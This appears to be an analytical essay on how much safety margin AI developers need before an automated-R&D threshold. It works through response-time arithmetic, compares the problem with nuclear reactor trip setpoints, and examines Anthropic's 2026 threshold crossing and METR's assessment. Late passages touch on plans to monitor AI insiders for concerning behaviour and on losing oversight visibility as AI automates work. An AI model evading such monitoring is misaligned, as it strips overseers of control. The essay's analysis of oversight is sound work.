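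The time precautions take is the hardest part to estimate, and security probably takes the longest. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting a model against theft. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for developers that have crossed the automated R&D threshold, so that they can withstand even attackers backed by leading states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

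AI companies appear to be at about SL3, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which describes SL3 as a defence against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A 2025 talk, *Security*, had put most leading companies at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. If both informal estimates are right, the companies advanced less than one level in about a year.

The clearest published schedules are for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and the think tank IFP describes two to three years of coordination across the US government to make SL5 available as an option. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which writes standards and advises AI companies, aims to make it more likely that these companies are protected against nation-state attacks by 2028, according to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*. SL4 should take less time,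 but moving from SL3 to SL4 in six months would still be fast.

### The margin for a twelve-month response

Suppose a developer assesses its models every three months, evidence takes two months to appear, the decision takes one month and the precautions take six. The response time is then twelve months. These are fairly optimistic figures for a pace threshold.

At a constant pace multiple of 2, the margin has to be 24 baseline months. If the pace starts at 2 and doubles every six months, the conversion from the previous section gives:

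margin = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(12/6) − 1) ≈ 52 baseline months

By the end of the year, the pace of research is eight times the baseline. In the first six months, while the developer finds out and decides what to do, research advances by as much as it would in 17 months at the baseline pace. In the next six months, while the developer builds precautions, research advances by another 35 baseline months.

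The last step accounts for twice as many baseline months as the other three together only because it comes last, when progress is fastest. Shortening any step by a month ends the response a month earlier and saves about 7.6 baseline months. The most important step is therefore the one that a developer can shorten by the most months.

| Change to the example | Response time, months | Margin at a constant pace of 2 | Margin if the pace doubles every six months |
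|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| Decision takes no time | 11 | 22 | 44 |
| Assessments every month | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| Developer acts on a forecast without waiting for evidence | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| Precautions prepared, so that they take one month | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| Any step takes three months longer | 15 | 30 | 81 |

Preparing the precautions in advance helps far more than the other changes. The last row shows how damaging a three-month delay would be. Three months is the difference between the shortest and longest intervals Anthropic allows between risk reports, and construction projects often overrun by more.

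In the previous section's example, AI is far beyond human experts 40 baseline months after the pace of progress doubles. Suppose a developer's response takes as long as the first 52 baseline months of progress after the doubling. If the developer waited for the doubling, it would finish almost two calendar months too late, so it would have to start that much earlier. Progress is still relatively slow before the doubling, so the earlier start would add fewer than 4 baseline months to the margin, whereas the same amount of calendar time at the end contains 12. A slightly lower threshold can therefore make up for a large shortfall.

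If the developer prepares its precautions in advance, it needs a margin of only 22 baseline months, and a threshold at the doubling is early enough. But if the precautions have to work by the time AI takes over the research, 18 baseline months after the doubling, the response still finishes nearly a month late. To finish in time, the developer would also have to assess its models monthly, which cuts the response to five months and the margin to 14 baseline months.

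### Precautions that take years

Suppose the precaution is SL5 and takes two years, the shorter of the IFP's figures. The whole response then takes 30 months. At a constant pace of 2, the margin has to be 60 baseline months. If the pace doubles every six months, the margin has to be more than 500 baseline months, or about 45 years of ordinary progress. That figure is not a literal estimate, since it assumes that the pace reaches 64 times the baseline. But no threshold for AI's research ability could be set that far below the danger point.

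A developer that wants such a precaution has to start work on it before the threshold is reached, and use the threshold only to decide when to switch it on. Anthropic does some of this through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its protections. Its plans include "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. The company grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, so the work may not be finished when the threshold is reached.

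Under the March 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the security standard it would need for AI R&D-4 by the time models reached the checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours. If that had worked as planned, the last part of the response would have taken almost no time.

If the full precautions were late, the same policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing a model on an isolated network used for nothing else. A stopgap like this might take weeks to set up instead of months. It has the same effect on the calculation as preparation, but only if someone has worked out beforehand which stopgaps would be good enough.

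### A waiting period for new models

Another way to gain time is to delay a new model's use in research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that developers should not be allowed to use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

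The wait affects the margin by setting aside time to assess each model before it speeds anything up. Amodei separately proposes a risk assessment for every new frontier model before internal use. Together these would replace an interval of three to six months with a check on each model. However, this helps little with pace thresholds, because nobody is using the new model for research during the wait.

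The wait also delays the danger point, though by less than one might expect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay full automation of AI R&D by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses agree, but this is weak confirmation because both use the AI Futures Project's model.

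If these delays carry over to the twelve-month example, the longer wait could allow enough time for the whole response. It would add four months to the ten between the doubling and AI far beyond human experts, for a total of fourteen. A developer whose precautions have to work by full automation would still have too little time, because the wait would add only two months to the six available, for a total of eight. The 14-day wait would add about a month to the ten-month interval, leaving the developer about a month short.

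*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a period of safety testing before internal deployment that would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, counting from the day the developer registers a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The same post quotes an AI Futures Project idea under which only models trained at least nine months ago could help with AI R&D. Nine months would cover the first three parts of the example and half of the time for precautions.

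### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an explicit safety margin. Developers train models in large steps and careful tests take time, so the company worried that a model might pass a dangerous level before anyone had checked it. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at a lower level than the one it was concerned about, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two.

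It chose a sixfold margin to fit the interval between tests, which it ran after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the test's threshold, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next test. It is then still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, so training can continue while the testers work.

If a normal year brings ninefold growth, as in Anthropic's later example, the sixfold buffer covers about 10 baseline months. The interval between tests uses nearly 8 of those months, leaving about 2 for testing. At twice the normal pace, the entire buffer lasts five calendar months. The example above requires a much larger buffer, since 24 baseline months correspond to an 81-fold gap and 52 to a roughly 14,000-fold gap.

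The comparison is a little unfair to the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause training until the precautions were ready if a test triggered before then. The buffer therefore had to cover only the time to discover the problem, not the time to build a response. In the example, finding out and deciding takes six months, which uses 12 baseline months at a constant pace of 2 and 17 if the pace doubles every six months. That is still more than a sixfold buffer provides, but much closer to it.

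A pause thus substitutes for a large margin, at least against dangers from the developer's own models, but it does not slow competitors. Crossing Anthropic's current threshold does not automatically halt development, so the margin now has to cover all four parts of the response.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that had no fixed buffer. Its staff would instead make informal estimates of how much a model might improve with further training and research. Anthropic explained in the later changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It had also found that specific methods could become outdated as research moved on.

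The company also lengthened the interval between tests, and would now reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, rather than three, of accumulated improvements made after training. Under the shorter interval, teams had tested often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic reported at the time that one set of evaluations had finished three days late. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, considered six months acceptable for now, but not once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. The calculation supports this, since three extra months use up 3 baseline months at the baseline pace but 29 in the accelerating example.

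Anthropic was right that it could not justify the figure of 6. Nobody can tell from a test score how much more effective compute a model would need to become dangerous, so nobody could have verified that a test gave a sixfold safety margin rather than a twofold or twentyfold one. A precise number can also give false comfort. Engineers can calculate how far below a reactor's safety limit to set an alarm only because they know the limit.

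However, uncertainty about the right margin is a poor reason not to state one. The company still has to decide how close to the danger point it will go, and unless it writes down a number, outsiders cannot tell whether the margin has shrunk. A reader commenting on Anthropic's announcement objected that the trigger now depended on the personal judgment of two executives. The reader later withdrew part of the criticism, because the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, but maintained that the earlier triggers had been more objective.

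Some margin did survive. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a researcher at the company explained that staff often spoke of a "yellow line", the test score above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. It lay below the "red line", where the capability would definitely be present. The gap between the two lines depends on how uncertain the tests are, so it shrinks as the tests improve. The precautions still take just as long to build, so a margin for response time has to be added on top.

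A rough figure can serve this purpose. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance with company policy, tentatively suggested placing one of Anthropic's thresholds two orders of magnitude below the next, measured by the risk before safeguards. If the upper threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower one would be 1 in a million. Stating a figure lets readers see the gap, argue about it and notice if the company later narrows it, even though nobody could justify choosing exactly two orders of magnitude over one and a half.

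A safety margin for AI R&D is probably most defensible when stated in calendar time, because a developer can measure how long it takes to respond even if it cannot locate the danger point. It can time its assessments and decisions, and rehearse its precautions. It could then commit to acting once it expects to reach the danger point within its response time plus an allowance for delays and mistaken forecasts.

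The 2023 policy includes a safety margin that could be used here, though it was written for a different problem. If someone reported a flaw that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic promised to fix it promptly, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. By the same rule, a 12-month response would need 24 months' warning. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, even the junior-replacement threshold gives only 16 months' warning before AI far surpasses human experts. A seven-month response, with precautions prepared in advance, would need 14 months' warning, which fits within the 16.

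## How nuclear reactor alarms are set below a known limit

Nuclear engineers also have to act before reaching a danger point, but they have good evidence of where it is and can calculate how much margin to leave. When a reading such as power or pressure goes too high, a reactor's protection system drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. This is called a trip or scram, and the reading that triggers it is called the setpoint.

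### From the safety limit to the setpoint

In the United States, the federal rule 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) requires safety limits on the variables that matter most for keeping radioactive material behind its physical barriers, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The reactor's automatic protection system must correct the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.

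Engineers simulate accidents to find out how early the system must act. They assume the system reacts only when a variable reaches a certain value, called the analytical limit. The simulation includes the time it takes for the signal to arrive and the rods to fall, during which power may keep rising. If the simulated reactor stays within its safety limits, the analytical limit is low enough. The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit covers this response delay.

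Real instruments are slightly wrong, so the setpoint has to be lower still:

highest setpoint = analytical limit − instrument error

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts a method for estimating this error that comes from an industry standard, the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). For each random source of error, engineers need a range that covers the error with 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence. If they have too little data, they must use a bounding estimate and document the reasons for it.

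Instruments also drift between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25 percent per six months, and the instrument runs for 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, the total is 1 percent. If each period's drift is random and independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 0.5 percent. Under the standard, the larger figure is the cautious choice for the safety margin, but the smaller one is the cautious choice for checking whether an instrument is faulty, because a generous tolerance could hide a fault.

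### High neutron flux at North Anna

Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) shows the calculation for a power station in Virginia. One of the station's trips responds to neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power and reveals surges too fast to show up in temperature or pressure.

| Level | Percent of rated power |
|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118 |
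| Highest setpoint that the error allowance permits | 111.7 |
| Highest acceptable trip point in periodic tests | 110 |
| Actual setpoint | 109 |
| Top of the normal operating range | 102 |

The error allowance is 6.3 percent of rated power. Dominion combines the random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, since they are unlikely to all be at their worst in the same direction. Adding them directly would give an allowance of about 13 percent and a setpoint just under 105 percent of rated power, uncomfortably close to normal operation. The largest error, 5 percent of rated power, comes from the process being measured, not the electronics. It accounts for so much of the total that eliminating drift would only reduce the allowance to 6.2 percent.

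The setpoint also has to be high enough to avoid needless trips. The same error in the other direction could make a reactor at 102 percent read as high as 108.3, while one at 118 percent could read as low as 111.7. Any setpoint between these readings will trip the reactor in the dangerous condition but not in the normal one, and 109 is between them.

Operators can leave a larger margin when the normal operating level is further from the limit. At Dominion's Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, the error allowance would have permitted a setpoint of 92 percent for the trip on high water level in the steam generators. Dominion kept the setpoint at 66.5 percent because the normal level did not go above 49 percent.

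Technicians use the figure of 110 in the table to check the instrument. They periodically feed in a simulated signal and note the value at which the channel trips. If that value is above 110, they declare the channel inoperable, even if it is below 118, because the channel's errors may be larger than the calculation assumed.

Some plants ran for decades on settings that did not fully use this method, even though it was available. At Surry, another Dominion plant in Virginia, the original settings made no allowance for the errors that periodic tests are meant to check. Dominion found many of these settings unacceptable by modern standards and revised 27 of the plant's formal limits in 2008, although only four setpoints had to change. The NRC reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions have caused operational problems and may have let some plants run outside their permitted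 conditions.

### The four emergency classes

People use a separate system to decide how to prepare for an accident. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines four classes of event, partly by whether a release could exceed the radiation doses at which authorities would act to protect the public. Plant staff have 15 minutes to classify an event once they have indications of it.

| Class | What sets it | Expected release | What the declaration starts |
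|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A possible decline in plant safety, or a security threat | None that requires action off site, unless safety systems degrade further | Staff stand ready and take the first steps of a response |
| Alert | An actual or possible substantial decline in safety, or a security event that could threaten staff | Minimal, far below the protective doses | Emergency staff get ready and keep outside authorities informed |
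| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | Below the protective doses beyond the site boundary | Response centres open, and the people needed for an evacuation take up their posts |
| General emergency | Actual or imminent core damage, or loss of physical control of the plant | May exceed the protective doses off site | Authorities begin prearranged measures to protect the public |

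The lower emergency classes mostly start preparations that take little effort, so a plant can declare one on uncertain evidence. *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021), an annual count by the consultancy Operations Support Services, lists nine unusual events declared by US facilities in 2020 and nothing higher. The plants later withdrew two of these. In one case, staff had mistaken smoke from an overheated transformer for a fire, and in the other, a helicopter hovering over the site turned out to be inspecting power lines.

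Nine declarations is far below the consultancy's benchmark of about 33 a year. The consultancy attributes the fall to revised criteria that tie declarations more closely to actual consequences. Some plants still used older criteria in 2020. Millstone, for example, declared an unusual event because people felt an earthquake, although its seismic instruments had not triggered. The consultancy estimates that power reactors would have had only three declarations if all had used the new criteria, not counting the two that were withdrawn.

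### Fewer unneeded shutdowns at the same limit

An operator loses about two days of production to an unneeded trip, according to *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012), a report for Idaho National Laboratory. In that time a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have produced 48,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $2 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Most of the plant's costs continue while it is off. The operator also has to buy replacement power to meet its contracts, according to *Costs in Context*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association.

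Unplanned automatic shutdowns, called trips or scrams, used to be common. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) puts the median number at 7.3 in 1980 and zero in 2000. The average fell more slowly because some plants still had trips. NRC data in *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* show that it fell from 0.64 automatic scrams per unit in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008.

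Operators achieved much of this by fixing the equipment that kept pushing reactors towards their setpoints. An early industry study, *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, traced most scrams to the turbine generators and the systems that supply water to make steam. Scram rates also differed considerably between plants of similar design and age, which suggested that the worse plants could improve without new safety limits. Owners of boiling water reactors set up a committee to share what they had learned, and in 1986 they extended its work to design studies and maintenance (*Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*).

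Quinn and colleagues examined 383 reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and found 96 that better equipment or procedures might have prevented. Feedwater controls caused about a quarter of the 96. The protection system caused another 16, mostly during maintenance or testing. A trip normally requires more than one channel to signal danger. In eight cases, the reactor shut down because technicians had tripped one channel for a test and a component elsewhere failed or had already failed.

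The remedies Quinn and colleagues propose include backup feedwater controls, a warning light for a channel that has already tripped, and less frequent tests where risk analysis supports it. They also suggest adjusting setpoints for some plants, but most of their remedies don't change the setpoints.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safety, has warned that too much emphasis on figures such as unplanned scrams could lead operators into unsafe practices, according to an NRC staff document. An operator who is worried about raising the count may wait too long to shut down a reactor.

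### What carries over to AI research automation

An AI developer could set its threshold below the point it considers dangerous and publish both, so that outsiders can see the margin. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is like a reactor setpoint placed almost at the safety limit.

Developers could also allow for measurement error separately from delay. They could use the North Anna calculation to test whether a pace threshold can work at all. Suppose every measurement of pace has the same proportional error as METR's estimate for Anthropic, which was 2 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A true doubling could then give a reading as low as 1.3, while progress at the normal pace could give one as high as 1.5. Because these ranges overlap, no setpoint could catch every doubling and avoid every false alarm.

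The overlap would disappear if the error in each direction fell from a factor of about 1.5 to less than about 1.4 (√2). That is a modest improvement, though METR's range is a judgment, not a 95 percent interval. OpenAI's fivefold test already avoids the overlap, since a true pace of 5 would give a reading of at least 3.3. But that threshold is easier to measure because it comes so late, so the delay remains.

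Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, but it could have followed the nuclear standard and replaced the buffer with a deliberately cautious estimate and written reasons for it. This approach would suit the parts of the AI margin that a developer can study, such as errors in staff surveys or the time between assessments.

AI developers could also check their tests periodically, as reactor operators check their instruments. A developer could state in advance when a test no longer counts as evidence, for example once models score near its maximum, as Opus 4.6 did on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Once a test reached that point, the developer would have to replace it or assume the model had crossed the threshold.

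### Where the comparison fails

The reactor calculation starts from a limit that engineers can investigate. They can heat fuel rods in a laboratory until the rods fail, and they can use physics to predict how a core behaves as its power rises. Nobody can safely push AI progress past the danger point to find out where it is, so there is no figure like the reactor's 118 from which to subtract a margin. Scientists who set alert levels for volcanoes and pandemics have the same problem.

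Uncertainty about where the danger point lies is much larger than any error in measuring pace. The danger point may arrive at the same time as a doubling of the pace or 40 baseline months later, depending on which one a developer chooses. At North Anna, removing a small error barely changed the allowance because most of it came from a larger error. Better measurements of AI progress would likewise show when a developer had crossed its threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough.

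Measurements of AI progress are also harder to calibrate. A technician can send a known signal through a reactor's instruments, but an AI developer has no known doubling of progress on which to test its methods. Developers have very few threshold crossings to learn from, while reactor operators have learned from hundreds of trips.

A reactor's power can also grow exponentially, but its protection system responds in seconds without anyone's approval, whereas an AI developer may take months to respond.

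Finally, an operator can restart a reactor after an unneeded trip, usually with little lasting harm beyond the lost production. An AI developer can also resume research after a pause, but its competitors may have overtaken it.

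## Anthropic's doubling threshold in 2026

Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated R&D in 2026, one of the few such crossings that developers can learn from. The threshold is met when progress becomes twice as fast, substantially because of AI, or when Anthropic expects this to happen. Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Before then, it had never published an estimated speedup as high as 2, although it had an unpublished estimate of 1.97.

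### The estimates from April to October

In April a doubling still looked far away. In the worked model, the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported gives a pace of only about 1.3 under the company's own low estimate of how much extra labour helps.

The gap had narrowed by August, when Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had as of July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR had recommended using such indicators, which change early, in its review of the previous risk report. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

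Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. Anyone who tracked Anthropic's progress through its public releases would have missed this model. The company was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had disclosed, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

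Anthropic also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in the card for one of its smaller Haiku models, according to Mowshowitz. Adding the latest internal models raised the figure to about 1.9x by early November. Part of this apparent rise through the autumn came from having more models in the data. The unpublished figure for July was higher than all three.

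### METR's assessment

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

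The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at the new rate brings about as much progress as 23 months at the earlier one.

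METR also had the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

The estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the data from Anthropic alone are probably the better guide. METR used its judgment to set a broader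 range of 1.3 to 3 that allows for such problems.

The recent speed-up would probably have looked larger if METR had used a baseline from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, which seems to have coincided with the arrival of these models in 2024. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes much of that faster period. This baseline suits Anthropic's threshold better, because the company has to compare its pace with the fastest extended progress it made without significant help from AI.

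Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. METR's finding has the same limitation because it concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. If a model improves quickly at mathematics and coding but slowly at choosing research projects, the index could rise twice as fast as before even if aggregate capabilities do not.

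Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration was tentative. For late 2025, METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's own account in August.

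Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Zinner reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Mowshowitz reports that it included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 but not the evidence most useful for judging whether the pace will keep rising.

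### The unpublished figure of 1.97

METR also read a private version of the August risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

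The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. At 1.2 a company might have a year or more to prepare, but at 1.97 it has to assume it may already have crossed the threshold. Over a full year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 11 days of progress at the baseline pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it is hard to see how that wording could have helped a competitor.

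METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, because if the best estimate is slightly under 2 and is more likely to be too high than too low, the chance of a true doubling is below one half but still substantial.

The later benchmark data did not settle the question either. If the error is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies about a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. This calculation covers only statistical error, not doubts about the choice of benchmarks and models. Even with eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR could not have distinguished a pace of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

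Measurement may not get easier. A METR post from November 20 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If a developer waits for clear evidence of a doubling, its tests may lose their value faster than the evidence accumulates.

### Three versions of a securities filing

Anthropic announced its determination in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it can sell shares to the public. It filed the statement on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner compared how the three versions describe the acceleration of research.

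In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but still stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

On November 10 Anthropic removed that statement, kept the admission about the past, and declared the threshold met. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

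METR published its findings on November 5, between the second and third versions, but Anthropic had already written on November 2 that the threshold might be close. By then METR had finished its work at the company, and Anthropic had probably seen at least some of the conclusions, because it had the right to redact them. METR's work may well have influenced Anthropic's decision to make the change, but the dates alone do not establish this.

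Investors can sue a company over misleading claims in a filing of this kind, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to leave out a threshold that it believed it had met. But the company also had a financial interest in how investors reacted. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $56 billion to $63 billion. Investors might see faster research as a reason to buy or as a warning of stricter regulation, so it isn't obvious which way the sale would have biased the company.

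The filing was a poor way to inform people other than investors, because many of those who need to act on a threshold, such as security researchers and officials, do not routinely read share prospectuses. Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic promised further reports, so a fuller explanation may follow.

### How Mythos 5.2 could be below the threshold

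The day before the determination, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff.

The two documents are consistent because they cover different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, while in the filing it assessed the company's progress across models, including some it had not yet finished. A single model has no pace of progress, because pace depends on how much better the next model is and how soon it arrives. Mythos 5.2 could therefore fall short of the threshold while Anthropic expected its successors to bring about a doubling.

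Another possible reason is the threshold's second baseline, progress without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace was 2 and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed. Other factors alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.2, so doubling this baseline would require a pace of about 2.4. On these figures, Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as in the past, but less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If the pace doubles every six months, it would take about seven weeks to rise from 2 to 2.4.

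Under this strict reading, Anthropic declared the threshold met slightly early, which was allowed only because the policy lets it act on expectations. Cotra, who works at METR, reads the policy differently, and is quoted by Mowshowitz as concluding from it and METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The disagreement is partly about the definition, so better data would not fully resolve it.

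A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Without a date or a number, nobody can later check whether the forecast was right. The company could have given a range, such as a pace of 2 to 3 within six months, without revealing how it planned to get there.

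### Whether the warning came in time

There is a good case that the threshold worked. Anthropic declared it met while its best released model still seemed far from replacing the research staff, so a threshold based only on full replacement would have given no warning. If the catastrophic risk was still as low in November as METR and Anthropic had judged it to be in July, the company gave its warning before the risk became high.

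The word "expect" was also useful. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". METR's trend averages about a year of finished models, so it lags behind the research. If the pace had risen steadily from 1 over the year and averaged 1.9, it would have ended at 2.8. The real rise was probably less steep, because other factors had already sped up progress in late 2025. Still, a company relying on this trend alone could have waited months longer for an unambiguous doubling.

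But Anthropic could have used the same clause in August. The current wording had been in force since July 8, and the acceleration in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic only had to decide whether it expected the figure to pass 2 soon, not whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. The policy also requires that AI be the cause and that the trend lead to further acceleration, and Anthropic may have doubted one or both. If so, it would have helped readers to know which.

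If the doubling had already happened by July 15, waiting until November 10 would have used up almost a third of the margin before full automation in the earlier example. Nearly four months passed between those dates, which at twice the baseline pace is almost 8 baseline months of progress. The example puts full automation 18 baseline months after November, so a company that had recognised the doubling in mid-July would have had about 26. Even a fairly quick recognition can therefore use up much of the margin, and four months is fairly quick compared with the example of a twelve-month response, in which finding out and deciding take six.

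Anthropic's response had also barely begun. On November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity and to use AI to search the records for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. The company also plans systematic alignment assessments, and wants its staff to become better at getting around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic warns in the filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI takes over more of the work, so a recording system is most useful if it is running before that happens.

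Security is probably further behind, since AI companies appeared to be about one level short of the SL4 that Anthropic recommends at this threshold. Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it started working toward SL4 in November and needed only six months, it would finish in May 2027. Research moving at a constant twice the baseline pace would have advanced another 12 baseline months by then.

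The argument that the threshold was triggered too late is therefore the stronger one, even if Anthropic noticed the doubling when it happened. A doubling would have been a reasonable point to activate precautions that were already prepared, but Anthropic was still working out its response when it reached that point.

A lower threshold would also have been easier to confirm. METR's data left it uncertain whether the pace had doubled, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.5. On that measure, a threshold of 1.3 would clearly have been crossed, and it would have been hard to dispute that even one of 1.5 had been. The all-developer estimate of 1.4 leaves more doubt about the 1.5 threshold. Anthropic's private figure of 1.97 suggests that it had probably passed both thresholds by mid-July, and it could have started its preparations then without settling whether the true number was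 just above or below 2.

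## What false and early alarms cost

If Anthropic had set its threshold at 1.3 or 1.5 times the normal pace, it would have gained months to prepare. It would also have had to keep precautions in place during those months, perhaps unnecessarily.

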